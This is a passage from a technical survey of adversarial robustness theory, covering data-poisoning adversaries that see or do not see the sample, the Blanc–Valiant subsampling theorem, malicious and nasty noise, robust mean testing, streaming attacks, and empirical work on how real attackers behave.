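An oblivious adversary with a budget of 0.005% can make the coin land heads 50.005% of the time. This raises the expected number of heads by 50, but the actual number varies by hundreds from one sample to the next, so the chance of a "yes" stays at about 1%.

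A sample-adaptive adversary with the same budget can count the heads before changing up to 50 of the million flips. If there are 500,237 heads, it turns 37 of them into tails, leaving 500,200, a multiple of 100. Every whole number is within 50 of a multiple of 100, so the adversary can always force a "yes". It can force a "no" with at most one change.

This algorithm therefore withstands the oblivious adversary but not the sample-adaptive one, and only a modified version could withstand both.

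### Running the algorithm on a random part of the data

To modify an algorithm that needs n examples, the defender collects a much larger number, m. The adversary corrupts this larger sample. The defender then picks n of the m examples at random and runs the original algorithm on them.

In the coin example, the defender might collect 100 million flips, of which the adversary can change 5,000. The defender then picks a million at random, including about 50 of the changed flips. The adversary could change the same number before, but now it can't control the exact number of heads in the sample, because the random choice alone makes that number vary by about 500 in either direction. The chance of a "yes" is therefore about 1% again.

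The defender has to make the random choice after the corruption, or at least in a way the adversary can't predict. An adversary who knew which million flips the defender would use could make all 5,000 changes among them, though at most 50 would be enough. The adversary may know everything else, including that the defender will choose at random. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the choice itself to be secret because the defender makes a new one each time.

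Here, the randomly chosen part of the data contains about the same share of corrupted examples as the whole, so the original algorithm still has to withstand them. The random choice only prevents the adversary from coordinating its changes. Gao and colleagues also trained on a small random part of the data, but they hoped to miss the poisoned examples altogether.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method works against adversaries who can only add examples. Their proof relies on the algorithm receiving only n examples. The adversary could replace its additions with many copies of roughly n²/ε of them, where ε is a small probability that the user picks, and this would almost never affect the algorithm. The number of meaningfully different corruptions therefore does not grow with m, while the chance that the sample is unlucky for any given corruption shrinks exponentially.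 With enough data, most samples are safe from all of them.

This result also covers Huber contamination and malicious noise, so those two models are equally powerful apart from the amount of data the defender needs. The argument does not work if the adversary can remove examples. Whether removing the 17th email helps the adversary depends on its contents, so the number of different corruptions grows with the sample.

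Blanc, Lange and colleagues also showed that if any modification of an algorithm removes the advantage an adversary gains from seeing the sample, running the algorithm on randomly picked examples does too. Random picking needs at most about the square of the number of examples that the other modification needs. They left open whether such a modification always exists.

### What the general theorem promises

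Blanc and Valiant proved that picking examples at random works for every cost function and every algorithm. It is enough to collect

m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / ε⁴)

examples. For any outcome the attacker might want, the sample-adaptive adversary's chance of success against the modified algorithm then differs by at most ε from the oblivious adversary's chance against the original. The modified algorithm is also efficient if the original is, since it does little more than pick n examples and run the original on them.

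"Polynomial" does not mean practical, however. Take an algorithm that uses 100 examples, an adversary who can only remove examples (so that d = 2), and ε = 0.1. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives

100⁴ × 0.48 / 0.1⁴ = 4.8 × 10¹¹.

The defender would have to collect 480 billion examples to use 100 of them. Under nasty noise, if each example is 1,000 bits long, d is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the defender would have to collect a million times as many. A defender with a million examples and d = 2 could protect only an algorithm that uses three of them.

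The formula is an upper limit, and some problems need far fewer examples. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. If 100 examples are enough against an oblivious adversary, then on the order of 100², or 10,000, are enough against a sample-adaptive one with the same budget.

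They also show that a sample-adaptive adversary who corrupts 5% of the data forces the tester to collect at most a constant factor more examples than an oblivious adversary who corrupts 5.05%. For this problem, seeing the sample therefore helps an attacker no more than being allowed to corrupt slightly more data. That can still help a lot, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny increase in corruption greatly raises the number of examples needed.

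Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which adversary they face should try using a random subset of their examples. Their theorem gives little support for this at realistic sample sizes, and using less data usually makes a model less accurate. The theorem is mainly useful to theorists, who can prove a guarantee against the simpler oblivious adversary and know that some version of it also holds against an adversary who has read the data. For some problems, the guarantee against this stronger adversary necessarily requires more data.

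### How the proof works

One half of the proof is easy because a sample-adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one by ignoring the sample, as Lechner and colleagues observe for adversaries that remove examples. The one difficulty is that the oblivious adversary has to keep to its budget only on average. A rule that corrupts each email with probability 5% will sometimes corrupt 60 emails out of 1,000, but the sample-adaptive adversary may change only 50. In a sample of m examples, the sample-adaptive adversary has to give up at most about 5√m changes on average. If m is large enough, the random part of the sample is unlikely to include any example where the adversary gave up a change.

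For the other half, Blanc and Valiant have to show that an oblivious adversary can do almost as well as a sample-adaptive one. They use a small example to show that there may be no single distribution D′ that gives the algorithm the same data as the sample-adaptive adversary does, which rules out the natural approach of looking for one. The sample consists of fair coin flips, the adversary may change half of them, and the algorithm uses two flips picked at random. A sample-adaptive adversary can change all the flips on the less common side, so that the sample is either all heads or all tails. The algorithm then gets two heads half of the time and two tails the other half. No single coin can produce this, because a coin that sometimes gives two heads and sometimes two tails must also sometimes give one of each.

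An oblivious adversary can produce the same data by tossing a fair coin in advance to choose between a D′ that always gives heads and one that always gives tails. Randomising does not make an oblivious adversary stronger, because at least one of the distributions it might choose succeeds at least as often as the average. To prove that seeing the sample helps an attacker little, it is therefore enough to show that, once the defender picks examples at random, every sample-adaptive strategy looks almost like a random choice among oblivious ones.

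To show this, Blanc and Valiant sort the possible corrupted samples into groups. Within each group, the n examples that the algorithm receives should be almost independent, and their distribution should be close to one that the oblivious adversary can afford. It is easy to achieve either property without the other:

- If every corrupted sample forms its own group, the examples are almost independent, because picking a few items at random from a long fixed list is much like drawing them independently. But a list of a million particular emails may be very different from the distribution of all possible emails, and an oblivious adversary could not afford to replace one with the other.
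- If all corrupted samples are in one group, the oblivious adversary can afford the distribution, but the examples may depend on each other, as the two coin flips do.

The solution is to reveal k randomly chosen examples from the corrupted sample and group together all samples that agree on them. In the coin example, where the flips are either all heads or all tails, revealing one flip determines the rest. In general, if the remaining examples still depend strongly on each other, revealing some of them provides a lot of information about the others. This cannot continue for long, because the adversary's choices contain at most ln d of information per example. Revealing about n² ln d/ε² examples is enough. This is a version of the pinning lemma, which researchers in statistical physics and in the theory of algorithms discovered independently.

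The revealed examples also give some information about the genuine data, which can push the distribution in each group beyond the oblivious adversary's budget. The resulting error is about n · √(k ln d/m). Keeping it below ε requires m to be about n² k ln d/ε², which becomes n⁴ (ln d)²/ε⁴ after substituting the value of k. In the example with 480 billion examples, k is about 700,000.

### Algorithms that use only averages

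The algorithm that counts heads is fragile because a single flip can reverse its answer. Many algorithms, called statistical-query algorithms, depend only on averages, which a single example can hardly change. Such an algorithm can access the distribution only by querying the average of some quantity between −1 and 1, and it must work with any answer that is correct to within a tolerance τ. One such average is the share of all emails that are spam containing the word "gasket". Each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

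Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that these algorithms need no modification. The defender answers each query by calculating the average over the corrupted sample and rounding it to the nearest multiple of τ. For k queries and a probability of failure δ, the defender needs on the order of

(k ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ)) / τ²

examples. This is about 14,000 for ten queries, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure, if the constant factor is left out. The same formula applies to clean data, although the constant may be different.

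Unless the procedure fails, all the answers are correct to within τ for some distribution D′ that an oblivious adversary could have chosen. An algorithm that works for every such D′ therefore works here too.

The proof is simplest for one query, where the adversary tries to make the query's average over the sample as high as possible. Changing one of the n genuine examples typically moves the highest average the adversary can reach by at most 2/n, so this maximum is nearly the same for almost all samples. The mean of this maximum over samples cannot exceed what an oblivious adversary can achieve, because mixing the corrupted samples together gives a distribution within the oblivious adversary's budget.

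For example, seeing a million coin flips gives an adversary almost no advantage in raising the share of heads. With a budget of 1%, an oblivious adversary can raise the share from 50% to 51%. A sample-adaptive adversary that sees the flips and turns 10,000 tails into heads also gets about 51%, give or take 0.05 percentage points from chance.

When there are several queries, the adversary might produce a combination of answers that does not fit any permitted D′. Blanc, Lange and colleagues show that some weighted sum of the queries would then have an average well beyond what the oblivious adversary could achieve. That sum is itself a single query, so by the first argument the adversary can almost never produce such a combination.

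This result covers a lot of existing work. Every algorithm that Blanc, Lange and colleagues knew of with a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could be written in terms of such queries. For example, the variance filter for poisoned data uses means and variances, which are both averages.

The general theorem is still useful because picking examples at random works for any algorithm, even one the defender does not understand. Blanc and Valiant point out that some problems have an efficient algorithm but no efficient statistical-query algorithm. Even where one exists, someone has to work out how to rewrite the original, and it is hard to predict how many examples the new version will need.

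### Malicious and nasty noise

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty one sees the entire sample and can remove examples of its choice. Blanc, Huang and colleagues showed that neither advantage matters much if the learner must succeed on every distribution of inputs.

Suppose that an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules with an error of at most ε under malicious noise at rate η, whatever the distribution. Then there is also an efficient algorithm that learns the class under nasty noise at the same rate, with an error of at most

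1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η).

"Efficient" means that the running time grows polynomially. With malicious noise at a rate of 10%, the best possible error with fixed labels is 11.1%. Applying the formula to this error gives 20.2%, just above the 20% limit for fixed labels under nasty noise. But the new algorithm randomises its predictions, and Blanc, Huang and colleagues leave open whether randomising could reduce the error further.

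The proof first deals with removal. Suppose an oblivious adversary removes all emails from a supplier who sends 4% of an organisation's mail. The remaining emails look like a clean sample from an organisation that this supplier never writes to. A learner that works for every distribution also works for this one, so its error on the remaining mail is at most ε. It may be wrong about all the missing mail, so if a share η is missing, the total error is at most ε(1 − η) + η. The adversary can also add false examples, but the learner can handle these because it already withstands malicious noise.

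The second step uses Blanc and Valiant's theorem to extend this protection to an adversary who sees the sample, but making the chance of failure very small this way would take too much data. The usual remedy is to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on another part reserved for testing. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can coordinate its corruption of all the parts, including the test data. They develop a different way to combine the models that avoids this problem.

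The equivalence depends on the learner working for every distribution. A learner designed for a single distribution may fail when the adversary removes examples, which is why the same researchers' artificial problems are easy under malicious noise and hopeless under nasty noise. This gap disappears if running time does not matter, because a learner can then search all the rules for the one that agrees with the most examples, and its error is proportional to η under either kind of noise.

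### Hiding the data and hiding the defence

Blanc and Valiant also use their theorem to address how much it helps to hide a data set from an attacker. They conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data. In principle, an organisation that keeps its email archive secret could get most of the same protection without the secrecy by collecting more email and training on a random part of it.

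The amount of data required limits this conclusion. An organisation cannot collect 480 billion emails, so if its algorithm depends on more than averages, keeping the archive secret may give it protection it could not get any other way.

The conclusion applies to targeted attacks as long as both adversaries know the target. In the earlier example with twenty small suppliers, the adversary needed to know which supplier to target but did not need to read the archive, because the instruction "reverse the labels on this supplier's mail" works for any sample.

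The theorem does not show how much hiding the defence hinders an attacker, because both of its adversaries know the algorithm. In the coin example, an attacker who did not know that the algorithm checks for divisibility by 100 would have no reason to turn over exactly 37 heads, even if he could see all million flips. Only experiments, such as the tests of the prompt-injection defence MELON, can show how much this knowledge helps an attacker in practice.

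The oblivious adversary also knows more than many outsiders, because it knows the distribution D exactly. An organisation that hides its archive may also hide what its ordinary mail looks like, and the theorem does not measure how much hiding this helps. Secrecy can limit an attacker's access too, since attackers cannot pick expired domains from a list of images they have never seen.

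## When an attacker gains from seeing the sample

Training on a random part of the data removes the advantage of an attacker who has seen the sample, but the defender may have to collect far more data. Some problems require this extra data, and for at least one problem no amount is enough. The known gaps between an attacker who has seen the sample and one who has not range from a small power of the sample size to infinity.

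### Detecting a change in the average

Suppose an organisation describes each email by d independent numbers, scaled so that last year each had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It wants to know whether the average email has changed, meaning that the vector of the d means now has a length of at least α. If the numbers follow a bell curve, statisticians call this problem Gaussian mean testing.

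A simple test adds up the vectors of this year's n emails and measures the squared length of the sum. If nothing has changed, the result is about nd, give or take n√(2d). A shift of length α adds α²n², so the test can detect it once n is well above √d/α². Estimating the new means would take far more emails, about d/α².

Suppose there are 600 emails, each represented by 10,000 numbers. The squared length of their sum is about 6,000,000 without a shift and 6,360,000 with a shift of length 1, and it varies by about 85,000 by chance. An adversary who has seen these emails can add one of ordinary length, 100, that points in the same direction as their sum. This raises the result by about 490,000 more than an ordinary email would, which is more than the effect of the shift. An adversary who has to write the email beforehand does not know where the sum will point. In 10,000 dimensions, almost any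 direction chosen in advance is nearly at right angles to the sum, so the email changes the result by about 5,000.

Better tests discard emails that line up too well with the rest. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, worked out how many examples the best possible test needs if an adversary corrupts a share η of them. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

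| When the adversary chooses the corruption | Examples needed | With d = 10,000 and α = η = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | √d/α² | 1 million |
| Before the sample exists | The largest of √d/α², dη³/α⁴ and the smaller of (dη)^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dη/α² | 1 million |
| After seeing the sample | The larger of √d/α² and dη²/α⁴ | 100 million |

In this example, the number of examples needed rises from n to n^(4/3). (Strictly, η has to be slightly smaller than α, because otherwise no test works.)

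The term dη²/α⁴ reflects how much an adversary can change the squared length of the sum without being caught. To avoid detection, the adversary gives each of its ηn emails a component of about 1 in the direction of the sum, which an ordinary email might have by chance. The sum has a length of about √(nd), so these emails change its squared length by about ηn√(nd). This equals the shift's contribution of α²n² when n is dη²/α⁴. With fewer emails, the adversary can fake a shift or hide one.

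The learner needs the same number of examples even if the adversary can only add emails, so this gap comes from seeing the sample, not from deleting parts of it.

A tester can also lose the benefit of secrecy if it looks at all the emails before deciding which to discard, because the genuine emails that remain then depend on the adversary's emails. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data at random, choosing the filter on one half and applying it to the other.

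Canonne and colleagues point out that if seeing the sample helps an attacker, keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning. For this problem, though, the benefit probably disappears in practice, because the test that exploits the adversary's ignorance relies on an exponential-time search. They also found a fast test that needs about dη²/α⁴ examples and withstands an adversary who sees the sample, and they give strong evidence that no fast test can use fewer, even under Huber contamination. Estimating the means also takes the same number of examples, about d/α², whether or not the adversary sees the sample.

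### Counting customers

Blanc and Valiant describe a simpler problem with a larger gap. Suppose an organisation wants to know how many customers write to it, and each email is equally likely to come from any of them. There are a million possible customer numbers, and either all of them or an unknown 10,000 are in use.

An attacker who sees the sample can usually tell whether there are 10,000 customers or a million by looking for repeated senders. Among 500 emails there are about 125,000 pairs. With 10,000 customers, about 12 of these pairs share a sender, and with a million customers, usually none do.

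An adversary who can delete half of the mail, but must choose what to delete before the sample is drawn, cannot hide whether there are 10,000 customers or a million. If there are 10,000, the remaining mail still comes from at most 10,000 customers, so the sample contains at least 12 matching pairs on average. If there are a million, deleting all mail from half of them doubles the expected number of matching pairs, but only to 0.25.

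An adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats. Among 1,000 emails from 10,000 customers, about 50 come from a sender who has already appeared. The adversary deletes these and 450 others, leaving 500 emails from 500 different customers. It can do the same with a million customers, so the organisation cannot tell the two cases apart. The customer numbers do not help either, because the organisation does not know which 10,000 might be in use. With 10,000 customers, this works until repeats make up more than half of the sample, which takes about 16,000 emails, of which the organisation would see 8,000.

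In general, suppose there are m possible customers and the organisation has to tell whether all of them write or only a certain small fraction. About √m emails are enough if the adversary has not seen the sample, but about m are necessary if it has, so the required number is squared. This adversary can only keep or delete each email, so the large number of possible emails does not explain the gap. Blanc and Valiant proved that about n⁴ examples are always enough against such an adversary, and this problem shows that the exponent cannot be lower than 2.

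### An infinite gap

Lechner and colleagues study a learner that estimates the distribution of the data instead of classifying inputs. They measure its error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true distribution and the learner's estimate give to any event. Because an adversary with a budget η can always cause some error, they call a class of distributions robustly learnable if, with enough data, the error can get as close as desired to some fixed multiple of η.

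Every distribution in this class has three parts. For example, suppose 90% of an organisation's email is the same automated notice. Another 9.9% comes from customers on a list, each equally likely to write. The list could be any finite set of customer numbers. The remaining 0.1% is an index message that identifies the list.

On clean data, the learner needs only one index message to identify the distribution exactly, and a sample of 5,000 emails has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. Other distributions in the class have the same form with different shares. If the customers and the index message together make up a share 1/j, the index message makes up 1/g(j), where g grows faster than j. In the example, j is 10 and g(j) is j³. A learner that can tolerate an error of ε can ignore the customers if their share is below ε, so it never needs an index message that is rarer than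 1/g(1/ε).

Now suppose that an adversary can delete 0.2% of the emails, which is ten from a sample of 5,000. The sample contains about five index messages, so the adversary can usually delete them all. The learner is left with the notices and about 495 customer emails, each from a different customer if the list is long enough.

A second distribution, whose list is a random half of the original one, would produce the same kind of sample. Every set of 495 different customers is equally likely in both cases, so the learner cannot tell the two distributions apart. But they differ by about 5%, so no answer can be within 2.5% of both. For at least one of them, the learner's error is 2.5% or more about half of the time, which is over twelve times the adversary's budget. If the customers' share is 1% and the index message's is one in a million, the same argument gives an error more than a thousand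 times the budget. So no fixed multiple of η bounds the error. A larger sample does not help, because the class always contains lists so long that repeats remain unlikely.

This adversary does not need to see the sample, since it can decide beforehand to delete every index message. Seeing the sample helps when the adversary can only add emails. Lechner, her co-authors and Shai Ben-David had proved in 2023 that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable when an oblivious adversary adds examples.

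An adversary who sees the sample can add messages that the rival distribution would have produced. If the full list is the true one, the adversary checks which 495 customers have written, picks at random a half-list that includes all of them, and adds about five index messages for it. If a half-list is the true one, the adversary adds about five index messages for the full list. Either way, the learner receives index messages for both lists, and every customer in the sample is on both.

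An oblivious adversary cannot do this. Any half-list it names in advance has only about a one in 2⁴⁹⁵ chance of including all 495 customers, and a single missing customer exposes the false index messages.

Lechner and colleagues also construct an adversary that, unlike the earlier one, does not need to know which list is true. It adds a random mixture of index messages for the full list and for several suitable half-lists. The genuine index messages then change the proportions of the mixture so little that the learner can rarely tell which ones are genuine. This adversary needs a budget several times larger, but still a constant share of the data.

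They call the problem somewhat contrived, unlike mean testing, but the result is not sensitive to the definition of robustness. For any fixed function of η that shrinks continuously to zero as η does, they find a class on which no learner can keep its error near that function's value.

### Why unlimited lists matter

The infinite gap is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, which covers every algorithm and every kind of corruption, because the amount of data the theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the number of values an adversary can give an example. With N possible customers, an index message has to identify one of 2^N lists, so the logarithm is proportional to N.

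For any particular N, a large enough sample defeats the adversary. If the full list is the true one, the sample eventually includes more than half of its customers, and no half-list contains all of those sampled. But the class has lists of every length, so no single sample size is enough for all of them.

Blanc and Valiant also show that picking examples at random cannot avoid this dependence, even for simpler tasks. Their proof uses an algorithm that answers "yes" only if every example it receives closely resembles another one. An adversary who sees the sample can design one example that resembles a group of genuine ones, and the groups can be larger if examples have more features. The adversary adds enough copies of each designed example that a random selection almost always includes one for every group. To prevent this, the defender has to collect at least on the order of n ln d/(ln n)²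 examples, where d is the number of possible values. This limit applies to random picking, so other ways of modifying the algorithm might need less data.

### Choosing which examples to replace

Blanc, Huang and colleagues constructed artificial problems that efficient algorithms can solve under malicious noise but not under nasty noise, where the adversary chooses which examples to replace. For a fixed distribution of inputs, that choice can lower the tolerable noise rate by any constant factor if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist.

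Each rule in the class has a secret key, and there are two kinds of input. The labels of the first kind encode the key in an error-correcting code, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of the second kind come from a pseudorandom function of the key, so they look like coin flips to anyone without the key. An efficient learner therefore has to recover the key from the first kind of input.

The code uses mostly zeros. Suppose a coded key has 1,000 bits, of which at most 10 are ones. A nasty adversary finds the examples that show a one and relabels them as zeros. The learner then sees 1,000 zeros whatever the key is, so it learns nothing about the key.

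A malicious adversary can only contradict genuine examples, not choose which ones disappear. When it contradicts one, the learner receives the same bit as both one and zero and can treat that bit as unreliable, which is less harmful than an undetected error. If the adversary contradicts only the ten ones, the contradictions reveal their positions, so it must also contradict many zeros to hide them. The code lets the learner narrow the key down to a short list of candidates even when a large share of the bits is unreliable. The learner then tests each candidate on the second kind of input.

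The nasty adversary's advantage here is that it chooses which examples to replace. It does not need to see the sample, because it could decide beforehand to change every label of 1 to 0. The learner also withstands strong malicious noise, where the adversary sees the sample but cannot choose which examples to replace.

This learner treats contradictions as a warning, but they have no effect on many other algorithms. If the training data contains the same email once as spam and once as ham, the pair doesn't change what these algorithms learn. For example, some algorithms use only averages of the label (+1 or −1) multiplied by some function of the input, so the two opposite labels cancel out.

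For algorithms that ignore contradictions, the tolerable rates of the two kinds of noise differ by at most about a factor of two. If an efficient algorithm of this type withstands malicious noise at a rate of 10%, there is an efficient algorithm that withstands nasty noise at any fixed rate below 5%, with almost the same error. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using twice as much noise. To replace a genuine email, it adds a copy with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the false email it wants. Blanc, Huang and colleagues prove that the factor of two cannot be improved if one-way functions exist. They leave open whether a learner can do better on any natural problem by taking contradictions into account.

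### Harm from correctly labelled examples

Added examples can do damage even if all their labels are correct. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) considers an adversary who sees n clean examples and adds others, all labelled by the true rule. The learner's error is still measured on ordinary inputs. On clean data, the best algorithms have an error of order d/n, where d is now the VC dimension of the class of rules.

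One of these is the one-inclusion graph algorithm. To classify a new email, it lists every way the rules in the class could label the training emails and the new email together. Whenever two labellings differ on just one email, the algorithm chooses which to favour. It makes these choices so that no labelling is passed over more often than necessary. At most two labellings match the known labels of the training emails. If there are two, they differ only on the new email, and the algorithm predicts the label given by the one it favours.

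Suppose 2,000 customers each have a main address and a second address that never appears in ordinary mail. Either all mail is ham, or all mail from one customer is spam and the rest is ham. In fact all of it is ham, and the training data consists of 1,000 emails from the main addresses of random customers. About 600 customers have written exactly once, and calling any one of them a spammer would change a single label. The algorithm therefore has to compare the labelling "all ham" with each of about 600 alternatives, and it can be designed to prefer the alternative in at most one of these comparisons. It classifies almost all new emails correctly.

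The adversary now adds one email from the second address of each customer in the training data, correctly labelled as ham. Calling one of these customers a spammer would now change at least two labels, so their labels are no longer in dispute. If the new email comes from a customer who is not in the training data, only that email's label is still in dispute. The algorithm has no reason to favour either label, and if it chooses at random, it is wrong half the time. About 61% of new emails come from such customers, so the error rate rises to about 30%.

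The algorithm's guarantee relies on the new email being interchangeable with the training emails. The adversary breaks this interchangeability by marking the customers already in the sample. An adversary that must choose its additions without seeing the sample cannot do this, and Larsen and colleagues prove that the algorithm's error is then at most d/(n + 1).

Other optimal algorithms train several models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. An adversary can raise the error of these algorithms to the order of d ln(n/d)/n by adding a constant number of examples. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is about seven times d/n, ignoring constants. Any rule that agrees with all the training data has error of at most this order, however many examples the adversary adds, because it also agrees with all the clean examples.

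These attacks exploit particular algorithms. In the examples that Larsen and colleagues construct, a majority vote among all the rules in the class makes no mistakes. Nobody knows whether some algorithm can always keep the error at the order of d/n. Training on a random part of the data does not settle this, because it increases the amount of data needed by a power of n, while the open question concerns only a logarithmic factor. For some problems with more than two labels, nobody knows whether the error can even shrink to zero.

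The same difficulty can arise without an attacker. Developers often examine their data before choosing what to add, so the additions also depend on the original sample. Larsen and colleagues give this as one reason for studying the problem.

### Watching a sample as it grows

An attacker may also see a sample while the system is still collecting it. Suppose a monitor keeps each message with probability 10%, and the sender can see which ones it keeps before writing the next. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev introduced this setting in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019). The sample should be representative, meaning that for every category in some family, the category's share of the sample is within ε of its share of the whole stream.

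The sender can prevent this when, for example, the messages are numbers and each category has the form "at most s". The sender starts with a wide range and submits the number in the middle. If the monitor keeps it, the sender repeats this in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Every number the monitor keeps is then smaller than every number it discards. After 1,000 messages, the sample consists of the smallest 100 or so numbers. If s is the largest of these, the category "at most s" makes up 100% of the sample but only about 10% of the stream.

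*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) extends the attack to reservoir sampling, where the monitor always holds k items and replaces old ones at random as new ones arrive. Over a stream of n numbers, there is at least a 50% chance that the monitor ever stores no more than 4k ln n of them. The attack makes these the smallest numbers in the stream, and the final sample is a subset of them. With k = 100 and a million numbers, the whole sample would then come from the smallest 0.55% of the stream.

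The attack needs a huge range, because each step halves what remains. With 64-bit numbers, this version runs out of room after about 64 steps. If the number of categories is finite, a large enough sample is therefore safe. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) gives the required size, ignoring constants, as

(ln|R| + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of categories and δ is the probability of failure. If the sender has to write the whole stream in advance, the VC dimension can take the place of ln|R|. For categories of the form "at most s", the VC dimension is 1, while ln|R| is about 44 with 64-bit numbers. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, the required sample grows from about 560 to about 4,900.

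A sender who watches the sample can decide along the way which category to distort, so the monitor needs a larger sample that represents all the categories accurately at once. Watching does not help the sender distort a category chosen in advance, because the monitor tosses a new coin after each message arrives.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that an infinite family of categories can be protected exactly when it is online learnable. In online learning, an adversary chooses inputs one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the correct answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even if some rule in the family is always right. This dimension is infinite for categories of the form "at most s" on an unlimited range, because the adversary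 can halve the range after each prediction, as in the attack on the monitor, and make the learner wrong every time.

The monitor needs the larger sample only if the sender can see what it keeps. If it hides its choices until the stream ends, it needs no more data than for a stream written in advance.

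## Whether real attackers adapt

These proofs assume that adversaries can do any computation at no cost, whereas real attackers have limited time and money. Several groups of researchers therefore object that security analyses focus on attacks that hardly anyone carries out and neglect those that occur in practice.

### How people evade detectors in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, for real attacks of the kind researchers study. They found no case that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

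A cybersecurity company also gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate genuine websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,000 pages. The researchers found that most of these were simply unlike anything in its training data. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, whose makers had used simple tricks known for decades.

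Facebook's spam detector shows why attackers may have little use for more advanced methods. It has four layers, and the upper ones stop attacks that rely on volume, such as sending thousands of test messages. Deep learning helps mainly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which action got them caught, or whether a model was involved.

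In a 2021 contest to get past phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Research papers rarely measure that work. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning. Only three of them gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

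These findings show that attackers seldom need gradients, but attackers can adapt without them. A criminal who sees a phishing page blocked, removes the logo and tries again is adapting to the detector's decisions. The phishing sample may also miss the most successful attacks, because it contained pages that left the detector unsure, whereas gradient attacks on images often make a model confident in the wrong answer. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

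Later work repeats the objection for other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on computer networks cannot see an intrusion detector's gradients or send it queries. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so it does not independently confirm their finding. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the threat models it examined apply to some systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have.

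Attackers can also ignore the model. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attacks on AI systems in which intruders exploited gateway software, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

### Attackers with no reason to be subtle

The usual limit on evasion attacks is the size of the change to the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this limit in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker in these papers receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. They did find attackers with looser constraints:

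| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No convincing example |
| The content of a given input | A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | A banned visitor who disguises his face while guards watch |
| A payload | A spammer's advertisement, or malware that still has to work |
| Nothing | A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone |

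A video pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers will put up with the worse picture. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

According to this criticism, real attackers know less than the assumed ones but are less restricted in how they can change an input. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time for handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network that nobody had broken within its stated limit on changes to the input. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digits readable. The attack used no information about the model or its training data and needed a median of six queries to cause an error.

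### Poisoning a model that trains on phones

Real poisoners may also have much smaller budgets than researchers assume. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examined federated learning, in which many devices train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a small selection of phones. Each phone trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates.

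Earlier studies assumed the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only feeds false data to the phones (data poisoning), and 0.01% for one who breaks into them and rewrites the updates (model poisoning). At their price of about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. They add that a team capable of this could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

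They give these accuracies for a server that simply averages the updates:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For the handwriting task, the paper's results section reports a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning, but the table lists 2 and 10 points.

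Plain averaging survives because most rounds include no compromised device. With 0.01% of devices compromised and 50 devices per round, only about one round in 200 includes one. Real systems can use up to 5,000 devices per round, which would raise that share to about 39% of rounds, and a single rewritten update can be large enough to ruin a plain average. The researchers also scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, which would hide a later collapse.

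Their result for a server with a simple defence is more convincing. The server shrinks any update u that is longer than a limit τ:

u becomes u · τ/‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the length of the update.

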